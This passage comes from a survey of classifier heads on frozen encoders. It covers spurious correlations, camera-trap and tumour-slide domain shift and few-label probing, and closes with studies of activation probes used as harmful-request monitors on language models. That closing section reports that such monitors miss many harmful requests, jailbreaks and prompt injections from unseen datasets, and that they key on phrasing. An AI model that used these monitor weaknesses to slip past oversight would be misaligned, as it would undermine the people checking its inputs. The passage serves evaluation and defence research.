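| Zero-shot | 36.6 | 74.0 | 6.0 | 39.1 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 70.7 | 68.8 |
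| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 60.7 |

Training an ordinary linear probe greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the training groups are very uneven in size. On CelebA, average accuracy still rose from 81.9% to 94.7%.

The adapters here compress and expand a vector much as LIFT's added modules do, but they sit after the encoder and transform the frozen vector z before the comparison with CLIP's text vectors:

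f(z) = W₂ · max(0, W₁z)

W₁ does the compressing and W₂ the expanding. Zhang and Ré found that zero-shot classification fails when groups of the same class lie far apart in feature space, and that ordinary adapter training doesn't always bring them together. Their contrastive adapter does this directly. For each class, it takes pictures that zero-shot CLIP got wrong and pulls them towards pictures of the same class that CLIP got right. It also pushes them away from the most similar pictures of other classes. For a misclassified picture u, the loss is

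loss(u) = −average over p of log [ e^(s(u,p)/τ) / ( e^(s(u,p)/τ) + Σ_m e^(s(u,m)/τ) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of the adapted vectors, p runs over the same-class pictures and m over those from other classes. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. A second loss keeps each picture close to the text vector for its class, with equal numbers of pictures that zero-shot CLIP got right and wrong.

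Across the nine benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 to 56.0 points over zero-shot classification. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 55.6 to 5.7 points on Waterbirds and from 80.7 to 28.9 on Living-17. The ordinary adapter was better on CIFAR-10.02 and on Living-17, whose training groups are nearly equal in size.

The adapter's only input is the frozen vector, so it can't add information about the picture. Its high accuracy on new test pictures means that the vectors already contained most of the information needed to classify the rare groups. Because the adapter is nonlinear, this doesn't show that a linear head could have used that information. On CelebA, a linear head was enough. Zhang and Ré applied a version of DFR to the same features, with two groups guessed from whether zero-shot CLIP classified each picture correctly, and its worst-group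 accuracy was 89.6%. On Waterbirds, the better of two such versions reached only 63.9%, either because the guessed groups were poor or because a linear boundary wasn't enough.

The choice of encoder also matters. On Living-17, a larger CLIP model did no better zero-shot than the smaller one, with 4.0% accuracy in the worst group, but an ordinary linear probe on its features scored 84.0%. On Waterbirds, the same kind of probe scored 65.9% with the larger model and 7.9% with the smaller one.

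More recent results on Waterbirds are higher. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports 90.8% for Group DRO on the larger CLIP model, using group labels for the training set. *A²* (2026) lists 94.0% for DFR with a newer encoder design, and 94.9% for DINOv2, a large self-supervised encoder, on centre-cropped pictures. The paper attributes the 94.9% to cropping, which removes much of the misleading background because birds in this dataset tend to be in the middle of the picture. Waterbirds therefore leaves little room to distinguish good methods, and a high score may not carry over to pictures where the animal can be anywhere.

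### Doing without group labels

Labelling the rare group can cost more than training, because someone has to know which feature is misleading and record its value for every example in the held-out set. For a harmful-content filter, this could mean labelling each message's dialect or the community it mentions. The contrastive adapter doesn't need these labels for training, but Zhang and Ré used them on validation data to choose its settings.

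Balancing classes helps when the rare group belongs to a rare class. About one in 15 blond people in CelebA is a man, so giving blond and non-blond people equal weight raises blond men's share of the total weight from 1% to about 3%. Hill and colleagues say this side effect explains part of the success of methods that use no group labels.

Automatic Feature Reweighting uses the first model's mistakes instead. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the model gave the correct class, and adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one at p = 0.9. Poorly predicted examples are more likely to come from rare groups.

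Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, retrain the head on equal numbers of the best- and worst-predicted examples in each class. Their method, EVaLS, also avoids group labels when choosing settings. They use the initial model to split the validation data into subsets that should contain different shares of the rare group, then choose the settings that perform best on the worst subset. The table gives their reported worst-group accuracies, all with encoders fine-tuned on the task.

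| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Training the head and choosing settings | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | Choosing settings | 90.4 | 82.0 | 68.7 |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4 | 85.3 | not applicable |

On the two image datasets, scores are three to five points lower without group labels. EVaLS fails on CivilComments, the closest of the table's three datasets to harmful-content filtering. Ghaznavi and colleagues consider this dataset outside the method's scope because the first model's outputs contain too little information about the groups. The rare group's share differed between the subsets by an average of 28.7 percentage points on datasets with strong shortcuts, but by only 0.8 points for the smaller class in CivilComments.

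Group labels can also miss a misleading feature. UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, has two such features, and the available labels cover only one. DFR scored 79.6% there and EVaLS 82.1%, a small difference given the variation between runs. In a constructed dataset with a known and an unknown shortcut, Ghaznavi and colleagues found that EVaLS's lead over DFR grew as the unknown shortcut became stronger.

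Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, try to weaken shortcuts without finding the groups at all. Training a linear head usually favours small weights, either through an explicit penalty or through the training procedure itself. They show that this amounts to a penalty of

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k, and v_k is the head's reliance on that direction after rescaling it to a variance of 1. If the background varies with a variance of 25 and the bird's shape with a variance of 1, relying on the shape costs 25 times as much. Whitening rescales the features and removes the correlations between them so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the two equally cheap.

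In their simulations, a misleading feature five times the scale of the true one agreed with the label in 90% of training examples. Whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy when there were more examples than noise dimensions. However, this benefit depends on how clearly the true feature separates the classes. Their theorem for larger numbers of noise dimensions gives the head's final weights. With class averages at +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in both features, the true feature counts about 46 times as much as the misleading one, after allowing for scale. With a standard deviation of 1, it counts only 1.7 times as much. Whitening would therefore help less if the encoder gave only a faint, noisy signal of an ocelot's spots.

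The latest Waterbirds result suggests that group labels matter less on this dataset than they used to. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% with group labels on the validation data and 89.3% without. The method uses its pretrained encoder only to weight the training images, so the result doesn't test a head on frozen features.

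A method that gives more weight to a rare group still needs some examples of it. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) addresses the harder case where every training waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. It uses CLIP-type models to build features meant to stay the same when the background changes, and reports nearly the same worst-group accuracy as in the usual setup, where 95% of training birds match their background. The method needs no pictures of the rare group, but the developer has to know that the background is the misleading feature.

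## Experiments on new places, new domains and few labelled examples

Waterbirds and CelebA test changes in group proportions, but at a new camera site the pictures themselves look different. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so a classifier can learn the background along with the animal. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on camera-trap models for British wildlife, cites earlier experiments in which tests on new pictures from the training cameras substantially overstated accuracy at new locations. The wildlife agency should therefore test its classifier head on pictures from cameras that supplied no training pictures.

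### Ten shifts, with and without a frozen encoder

Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning can spoil good features for unfamiliar inputs, but only in a two-layer linear network. They then compared a linear probe, full fine-tuning from a new head, and probing followed by fine-tuning on ten shifts in real images. They trained and chose settings using only images from the original distribution. The encoder was CLIP for the four shifts that start from ImageNet and a ResNet-50 for the other six.

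| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training, average | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Ten shifts, average | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Sketches to photos, clip art and paintings (DomainNet) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| New kinds of the same animals (Living-17) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| New kinds of the same objects (Entity-30) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
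| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, a similar set from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a close copy | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Three shifts account for most of the probe's 6.9-point average lead over full fine-tuning. It led by 24.2 points on DomainNet, 18.2 on artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, and 17.9 on photos that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. Its average lead across the other seven shifts was about one point.

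Full fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 (71.5% against 69.7% on the latter), which were designed to replicate the original datasets closely. It also did better on the new kinds of animals in Living-17, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues switched to an encoder with weaker features. The frozen encoder's advantage therefore seems to require both good features and a large change in the images, as the theorem assumes.

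Overfitting doesn't explain the result. In one test, Kumar and colleagues used accuracy on the shifted data to choose the learning rate and when to stop fine-tuning, which a developer without labels from the new domain couldn't do. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe.

These 2022 results don't include separate figures for rare classes. Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of probing to grow as encoders improved. The probe's lead was larger with CLIP (10 points) than with ResNet-50 (5 points), but the distribution shifts also differed. Later camera-trap experiments with CLIP and with a specialised biology model gave mixed results.

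### Rare species at unseen camera sites

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, studied a problem closer to the wildlife agency's. They used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs of 182 species from the WILDS benchmark. They drew sets of 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 pictures from the 129,809 training pictures, keeping the species' uneven proportions but including at least one picture of each. The smallest set has between 1 and 480 pictures per species, with an average of about 7.5. They tested on new pictures from the training cameras and on pictures from other cameras.

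They report balanced accuracy. WILDS itself scores iWildCam by macro-F1, which also gives every species equal weight but takes false alarms into account. It averages this score over the species:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a head finds 8 of 10 ocelots but also labels 32 other animals as ocelots, its recall for ocelots is 80% and its precision is 20%, which gives an F1 of 0.32. Balanced accuracy counts only recall, so a method that improves balanced accuracy by predicting rare species more often could lower macro-F1.

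The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the three small training sets. It also includes Camelyon, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides. DINO is a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet images, and the DINO and CLIP encoders here have the same basic design.

| Encoder and training | iWildCam: familiar cameras | new cameras | Camelyon: familiar hospitals | new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
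| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, head only | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| DINO, head only | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| CLIP, probe, then fine-tuning | 29.9 | 24.5 | 81.7 | 76.2 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 31.1 | 30.0 | 91.2 | 87.8 |

WiSE-FT fine-tunes the whole of CLIP, starting from the text vectors, and then mixes the new weights with the original ones:

weights = (1 − α) × original + α × fine-tuned

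On iWildCam, mixing the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) did 10.9 points better at new cameras than training a head on frozen CLIP features. A frozen encoder therefore wasn't the best choice there, even with few labels and a change of place. Mixing in the original weights may have preserved what fine-tuning would otherwise have damaged. Probing followed by fine-tuning, without mixing, was also better than the head alone.

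Extra labels helped the linear head on frozen DINO features less than they helped WiSE-FT. At new cameras, the head scored 13.8%, 21.9% and 23.8% as the training set grew, while WiSE-FT scored 22.9%, 31.6% and 35.4%. The last doubling of the data added 1.9 points for the head and 3.9 for WiSE-FT. This suggests that the frozen features, or what a linear head can extract from them, were starting to limit performance. Singh and colleagues didn't train a head on labels from the new cameras, so their results don't show how much of the error came from a badly placed decision boundary.

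The two test sets also differ in difficulty. Zero-shot CLIP used none of the training pictures, yet it scored 7 points higher at the new cameras than at the familiar ones. The DINO head's fall from 27.4% to 19.8% therefore probably understates the harm from moving to new sites.

To judge whether a method improves robustness, Singh and colleagues compare its accuracy on new data with the accuracy they would expect from its score on familiar data. They fit a curve to ordinary models:

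expected new accuracy = σ(w × logit(familiar accuracy) + b)

The logit of an accuracy a is log[a / (1 − a)], and σ turns the result back into a fraction. For iWildCam, w is 0.85 and b is −0.496. With 12,973 training pictures, WiSE-FT scored 31.8% at familiar cameras. Its expected score at new cameras was therefore 24%, but it scored 31.6%. It was the only method tested that gave significant gains across iWildCam, Camelyon and ImageNet for most training-set sizes.

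The choice of head mattered too. On frozen features from MSN, another self-supervised encoder, logistic regression scored 20.0% at new cameras, the nearest class mean 20.7%, and a head based on cosine similarity 14.6%. This 6-point spread is about twice the spread among the five encoders of the same design in the comparison. The ranking depended on the task, and on the tumour slides the cosine head beat both others by more than 5 points. The cosine head was also trained on randomly altered copies of the pictures, which may account for part of the difference.

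Newer encoders may separate species better. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) cites work in which frozen features from DINOv3, a successor to DINO, clustered camera-trap images by species almost perfectly. Clustering doesn't test whether a head trained on fifteen ocelots at old sites will recognise ocelots at a new site.

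### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Camelyon has two equally common classes, normal tissue and tumour, so it tests domain shift without rare classes. Singh and colleagues trained on 1,500, 7,500 or 15,000 small images per class from some hospitals and tested on images from another.

With more labels from the old hospitals, the accuracy of a head on frozen DINO features fell at the new hospital, from 86.4% with the smallest set to 83.9% and then 82.7%. The head may have increasingly fitted details specific to the old hospitals, such as slide staining. That would agree with Shi, Torr and colleagues' result on tumour slides, where a head retrained on the new hospital's data recovered most of the lost accuracy.

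The strong WiSE-FT result on Camelyon came from the fully fine-tuned network alone. Singh and colleagues chose the mixing coefficient α on data from the familiar hospitals, and the best value was 1, which means no mixing. With α at 0.5, average accuracy at the new hospital was 60.0% instead of 87.7%. Zero-shot CLIP was close to chance on these slides, so mixing in its original weights lowered accuracy.

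Full fine-tuning did better at an unseen hospital than a head on frozen CLIP or DINO. This is consistent with the feature-distortion theorem, which requires features that already suit the task, whereas CLIP learned mostly from ordinary web images. But it is evidence against a general rule that freezing the encoder is safer when the domain changes. The training method also mattered, since probing followed by fine-tuning did slightly worse than the head alone. Its accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across two runs on the smallest training set.

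### Heads on earlier layers

A classifier can take its features from any layer of a frozen encoder, not just the last. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) attached a separate linear head to each layer of trained image networks and trained the heads either on the original data or on labelled examples from the shifted data. They compared the best earlier layer with the last layer before the original head.

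The table shows worst-group accuracy with heads trained only on the original data. MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several misleading features.

| Dataset | Last layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 56.0 | 82.0 |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8 | 46.0 |

The gains were smaller when the images themselves changed. On CIFAR images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, earlier layers were better by one to five points on average. On ImageNet classes shown as silhouettes or with the texture of another object, the average gain was about two points. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings, it was 0.3 points.

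An earlier layer contains at least as much information about the picture as the last layer, because the network computes the last layer from it. When a head on the earlier layer is more accurate, either the later layers have dropped a useful detail, or the last layer still contains it but the head there relies on something else.

Waterbirds is an example of the second problem. With plentiful labels from balanced data, classifiers on the last layer and the layer before it scored 93.9% and 94.0% in the worst group, so the last layer still had the information. With only the original, skewed data, they scored 79.4% and 86.7%, so a good boundary was easier to learn from the earlier layer.

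The results on coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue to the label, look more like a loss of detail in the last layer. Even with plentiful labels from the shifted data, a linear head on the best earlier layer of a ResNet was 16.8 points more accurate than one on the last layer. Nonlinear heads gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the last layer kept the detail in a form that a linear head couldn't use well. The gap was only 1.1 points in a vision transformer, the type of model used as the CLIP encoder in the LIFT experiments.

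Uselis and Oh also looked at how far test pictures lie from training pictures of the same group in each layer's features. For group g, their score is

sensitivity = | 1 − (average distance from training to test pictures) / (average distance between training pictures) |

A score of 0 means that test pictures are as far from the training pictures as the training pictures are from each other. In CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had higher scores in the last layer than in earlier ones. Uselis and Oh suggest that the last layer may have memorised the few minority examples in its training data.

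The networks in this study were all trained on the benchmark's own data, so the large gains may not carry over to frozen CLIP. SciLT tested the second-to-last layer of an adapted CLIP on chest X-rays and found only a small gain for rare diseases and none overall. Uselis and Oh also chose the layer using labelled validation data from the shifted distribution, even when they trained the head without such data, so an agency with no labels from the new site would have to guess which layer to use.

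### Fitting a head with a handful of new labels

Suppose the agency labels a few pictures from the new site. Retraining all the head's weights on them can fail because there are far more weights than examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Project and Probe*, reduce the number of weights in two steps, with the encoder frozen throughout:

1. On the plentiful old data, learn a direction in feature space that predicts the label. Then learn another at right angles to it, and continue until there are d directions.
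2. Describe each new picture by its d positions along these directions, and fit a small linear head to the labelled pictures from the new site.

For example, one direction might respond mainly to an animal's markings and another to the background. Both help to predict the species at old sites. At a new site, the head can learn from few labels to use the markings and ignore the background, because it has only a few weights to set.

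Their theory describes the cost of choosing d. Leaving out constants and a term that doesn't depend on d, the extra error with M new labels is at most about

‖the part of the ideal new head outside the d directions‖ + √(d / M)

As d grows, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Going from 1,024 features to 16 directions cuts the second term to an eighth. But if classification at the new site depends on a detail that none of the 16 directions captures, more labels will not recover it. Large shifts therefore require more directions, as Chen and colleagues found in their experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

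The table gives accuracy on two of their six datasets, with equal numbers of new labels for every class.

| New labels per class | Living-17: standard probe | Living-17: Project and Probe | Satellite images: standard probe | Satellite images: Project and Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 91.2 | 17.5 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

The gains here range from 0.4 to 4.7 points, less than the 5–15% that Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract for their four main datasets. They chose d, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights using a labelled validation set from the new distribution, which a team with only one label per class wouldn't have.

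It is unclear how well the method would work for ocelots. The directions come from the old data, where thousands of pictures of deer influence the training loss far more than fifteen of ocelots do. A direction that matters only for ocelots might not be among the first 16. Balancing the old data could reduce this risk, but Chen and colleagues report average accuracy on balanced samples, which doesn't test this.

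### One camera over many months

Very few of these studies test rare classes and domain shift together. The ten-shift experiments and Project and Probe report average accuracy, and Camelyon has two equally common classes. Singh and colleagues combine rare species with new cameras on iWildCam but report only an average over all species.

The other study here that combines them, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026), covers 546 cameras over at least six months each. The cameras stayed in place while the season, vegetation and animals changed. Jeon, Tian and colleagues split each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, trained on all the periods so far, and tested on the next. They started from BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-type model trained on biological data that can name over 800,000 species, and assumed that the species living near each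 camera were known.

Without training on local pictures, even this specialised encoder had uneven results, with balanced accuracy above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The local data were also very skewed. On average, the two most common species supplied about 4,500 of a camera's pictures (71%), and the two least common supplied about 49.

The table gives average balanced accuracy at 20 cameras that Jeon and colleagues chose to cover the range of zero-shot results.

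| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 75.8 |
| Full fine-tuning on past periods | 53.2 |
| Lightweight fine-tuning with Balanced Softmax, past periods | 82.2 |
| The same, with training data from all periods | 90.4 |

Full fine-tuning on local pictures scored 22.6 points lower than the zero-shot model, which had no local training. The lightweight method, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trainable matrices to some of them. LoRA with Balanced Softmax beat the zero-shot model at 15 of the 20 cameras and did worse at the other five. It helped most where zero-shot accuracy was poor.

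Change over time was only part of the problem. When Jeon and colleagues trained on labelled pictures from every period, so that nothing in the test period was new, full fine-tuning was still worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 cameras. The lightweight recipe reduced that number to 72. The 8.2-point gap between the last two rows of the table is a rough measure of the harm from change over time, and probably an overestimate, because training on all periods also provides more pictures.

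On the 20 selected cameras, with training data from all periods, LoRA alone and Balanced Softmax alone each improved on full fine-tuning by less than one point. Most of the gain came from using both. This agrees with the results on the long-tail benchmarks, where a frequency correction and limited changes to the encoder worked well together. The comparisons don't include a retrained head on frozen BioCLIP 2 features, so they don't show whether the encoder had to change.

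Jeon and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the scores of species that were absent or scarce in the latest period, much like the offsets for prior shift. This and two other corrections (mixing in the original weights and going back to a model from an earlier period) narrowed the remaining gap. But they used labels from the future test period to pick the best settings, so the gains are an upper limit on what an agency could expect.

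They evaluate species with fewer than 10 pictures in a period separately and leave them out of their main results. The agency's 15 ocelot pictures, spread over six months, come to two or three per period, so they would not count towards the figures above.

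## Experiments on detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar kinds

Developers of AI assistants have a problem similar to the new-camera problem. They train a detector on the harmful requests they have collected, but people later send requests on other topics and in other words. Activation probes are one option for the detector, and they add little computation because they use activations that the assistant computes anyway. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a frozen network contains and later used them as safety monitors.

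### How to train a probe on a language model

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, describe a typical method. A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer of the model produces a vector of activations for every token. The developer runs labelled prompts through the frozen model, picks a layer and averages its vectors h over the T tokens of each prompt:

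z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

A linear score then gives the probability that the prompt is harmful:

P(harmful) = σ(w · z + b)

Logistic regression finds the w and b that best fit the labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, z has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters. Many studies use the last token's vector instead of the average, because the model computes that vector from the whole prompt.

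The head does not have to be linear. Oldfield and colleagues added terms that multiply activations together, which on some models raised accuracy by up to 10% for particular categories of harmful prompt. However, their training and test prompts came from the same dataset, and a later experiment found that a more flexible head can do worse on unfamiliar data.

### Few examples, uneven classes and wrong labels

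*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested probes under difficult conditions on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Most of the tasks are unrelated to harm. The features were last-token activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

The experiments tested whether a sparse autoencoder would help. This second network converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in which each entry ideally stands for one recognisable concept. If an entry already stood for the concept of interest, a probe might need fewer examples to detect it.

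They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of deliberately wrong labels from 0% to 50%. In eight further tasks, they changed the test inputs, for example by translating the text into another language. In all four conditions, plain logistic regression had a higher average ROC-AUC than the sparse-autoencoder probes.

They also used validation data to choose the best of several methods for each task. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to those methods did not improve the average score at any training-set size or class ratio. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected the probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Logistic regression therefore performed better than a more elaborate alternative, though not necessarily well on every task.

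The class-ratio experiment is less demanding than it sounds. The test set always had the same class ratio as the training set, so there was no prior shift, and ROC-AUC does not depend on the ratio anyway. A 5% share is also fifty times the rate of one harmful message in 1,000. The example filter, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has a precision of about 8% when one message in 1,000 is harmful and about 83% when 5% are.

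### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe used ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Average accuracy on held-out data was 0.90 and varied little between kinds of harm.

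The test on unfamiliar data used one detector that took the highest score from the 55 probes. It was run on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection, and 100 school maths problems. Average accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Most errors were harmful requests missed in the model's first and last layers, and the middle layers did much better. Because the test used only the combined detector, the results don't show for which of the 55 kinds accuracy fell most.

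The 0.90 figure is unreliable. Shah and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data for testing, which is only two of the 20 prompts if they split the data by prompt. If they split it by token, the same prompts appeared in both training and test.

The 55 probes were also nearly identical. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in their weights. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents harmfulness along roughly one direction. But every probe used Alpaca prompts as harmless examples, so the shared direction might partly separate Alpaca's style from everything else. The highest-scoring words give this possibility some support. Nine of the top ten words for weapons in one layer were also in the top ten for data theft in another, and they included "the", "spokesman" and "Halifax".

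### Holding out whole datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much probes depend on having seen a dataset before, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Besides plain harmful requests, the datasets include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in emails or other material that a model processes. Six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can label its prompts correctly.

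Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets, trains on four-fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. Fomin compared this with training on all the datasets except one, testing on the one left out, and repeating the process for each dataset.

| Model | ROC-AUC, familiar datasets | ROC-AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
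| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. On Llama, the probe found 90.8% of the harmful requests in the AdvBench dataset but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the business emails in another.

At the default threshold, the probe found 69.7% of harmful requests and had a false positive rate of 6.8%. A stricter threshold lowered these to 64.7% and 3.7%. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 1% at the first threshold and under 2% at the second. LlamaGuard, a language model that Meta trained to classify harmful conversations, found 97.4% of harmful requests at a false positive rate of 3.0%, but this comparison favors LlamaGuard because its training covered this type of request. It did much worse than the probe on jailbreaks and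 injections.

A probe tested on an unseen dataset may still have trained on similar requests from other datasets, so Fomin also left out whole categories. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. This is the paper's closest test of detecting an unfamiliar kind of harm, because the probe had trained on jailbreaks and injections but on neither collection of plain harmful requests.

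On Llama, more elaborate heads scored well below logistic regression on unseen datasets. A two-layer network had a ROC-AUC of 0.841, and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features had 0.838. On Gemma, however, the sparse-autoencoder probe was more accurate than the ordinary probe (76.2% against 68.3%), so the earlier finding of no average gain doesn't hold for every model and task.

### Why familiar data give higher scores

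Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, report much better results for the same Llama model. Their head, a six-layer neural network on the last token's activations, had an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. They trained and tested it on separate parts of the same datasets. From WildJailbreak they used only the plain prompts, not the adversarial ones, which were written to get past safeguards.

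The training and test parts of one dataset often contain prompts written by the same people or the same program, in the same format and about the same topics, with labels that follow the same rules. A probe can use any of these similarities to raise its test score. Fomin measured the effect on six datasets that have official test sets. On one collection of prompt injections, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included examples from that collection and 69.1% when it didn't. On a collection of attempts to extract a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. On a third dataset it fell by only 1.2 points, so high accuracy on familiar data sometimes carries over to unfamiliar data, but the score alone can't be used to tell when it will.

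Such datasets also have a much higher proportion of harmful requests than real traffic. Khatri and colleagues report a precision of 99.7% on WildJailbreak. If half the test prompts were harmful, that precision and the reported recall would imply a false positive rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, precision would drop to about 25% if one message in 1,000 were harmful, even if the probe worked equally well on new kinds of request.

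### Asking the model to classify the request

The result also depends on where in the text the developer takes the activations. On Llama, Fomin's probe detected 42.8% of HarmBench requests when it used activations from the end of the user's message, and 65.0% when it used activations from a few tokens later, just before the model's reply. The same change cut recall on a set of email injections from 71.4% to 29.1%.

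In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added text after the user's message and took the activations at the end of that text. The system then discarded the added text, so the reply didn't change. They tried several additions of similar length, including an unrelated fact, a request to read the message carefully, an instruction to classify it as "A" or "B" that didn't define the letters, and an instruction to classify it as malicious or benign.

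They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and again tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training data. They compared every dataset's malicious prompts with one shared pool of harmless prompts. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, in percent, with recall measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | ROC-AUC: nothing added | "A" or "B" | malicious or benign | Recall: nothing added | "A" or "B" | malicious or benign |
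|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 30.9 | 22.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 91.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 17.8 | 35.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.2 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 34.7 |

By ROC-AUC, the meaningless labels worked almost as well as the real ones. But on Llama, recall at a 1% false positive rate was lower with the meaningless labels than with nothing added, and much higher with the real ones. On HarmBench, naming the classes raised Llama's recall from 24.2% to 44.8%. Even with the best average recall in the table, about half the malicious prompts go undetected, and if one message in 1,000 were harmful, precision would be about 5%.

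On Gemma, the added text seems to help by making different attacks look more alike. For each dataset, David and Fomin subtracted the average harmless vector from the average malicious one. Without added text, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18, so a direction learned from one kind of attack was of little use for detecting another. Adding an instruction to classify raised the similarity to 0.90. Llama and Qwen needed less help, since a direction computed from the other datasets already separated malicious from harmless prompts in an unseen dataset, with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 on Llama and 0.96 on Qwen.

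This method keeps the model's weights frozen, but the features change because the model processes a different text. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the original features contained everything the probe needed. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

### Words and style, or a concept the training data don't isolate

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes learn trigger words and phrasing instead of harmfulness. They trained each probe on one harmful dataset and Alpaca. Accuracy was above 98% on familiar data, but the probes found at most 30.5% of HarmBench requests, and for one model they found none. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on familiar data, usually above 95%.

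The word counts show that vocabulary is enough to tell the datasets apart, but not whether the probes rely on it. To test that more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts with something innocuous while keeping the grammar. The probes still flagged 63–92% of the resulting harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased these prompts, the share flagged fell to 17% or less. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Probes also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

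This is good evidence about what those particular probes used, but weaker evidence about what the features contain, because the training data did not penalize relying on phrasing. If nearly all the harmful examples share a style that Alpaca lacks, style predicts the label as well as harm does, just as water predicted waterbirds. Wang and colleagues also found that the same models, when asked directly, correctly classified at least 96.5% of harmful requests and 99.8% of harmless ones. The models can evidently distinguish harmful requests after reading the question, but this doesn't settle whether a probe could find the distinction in the activations when the question isn't asked.

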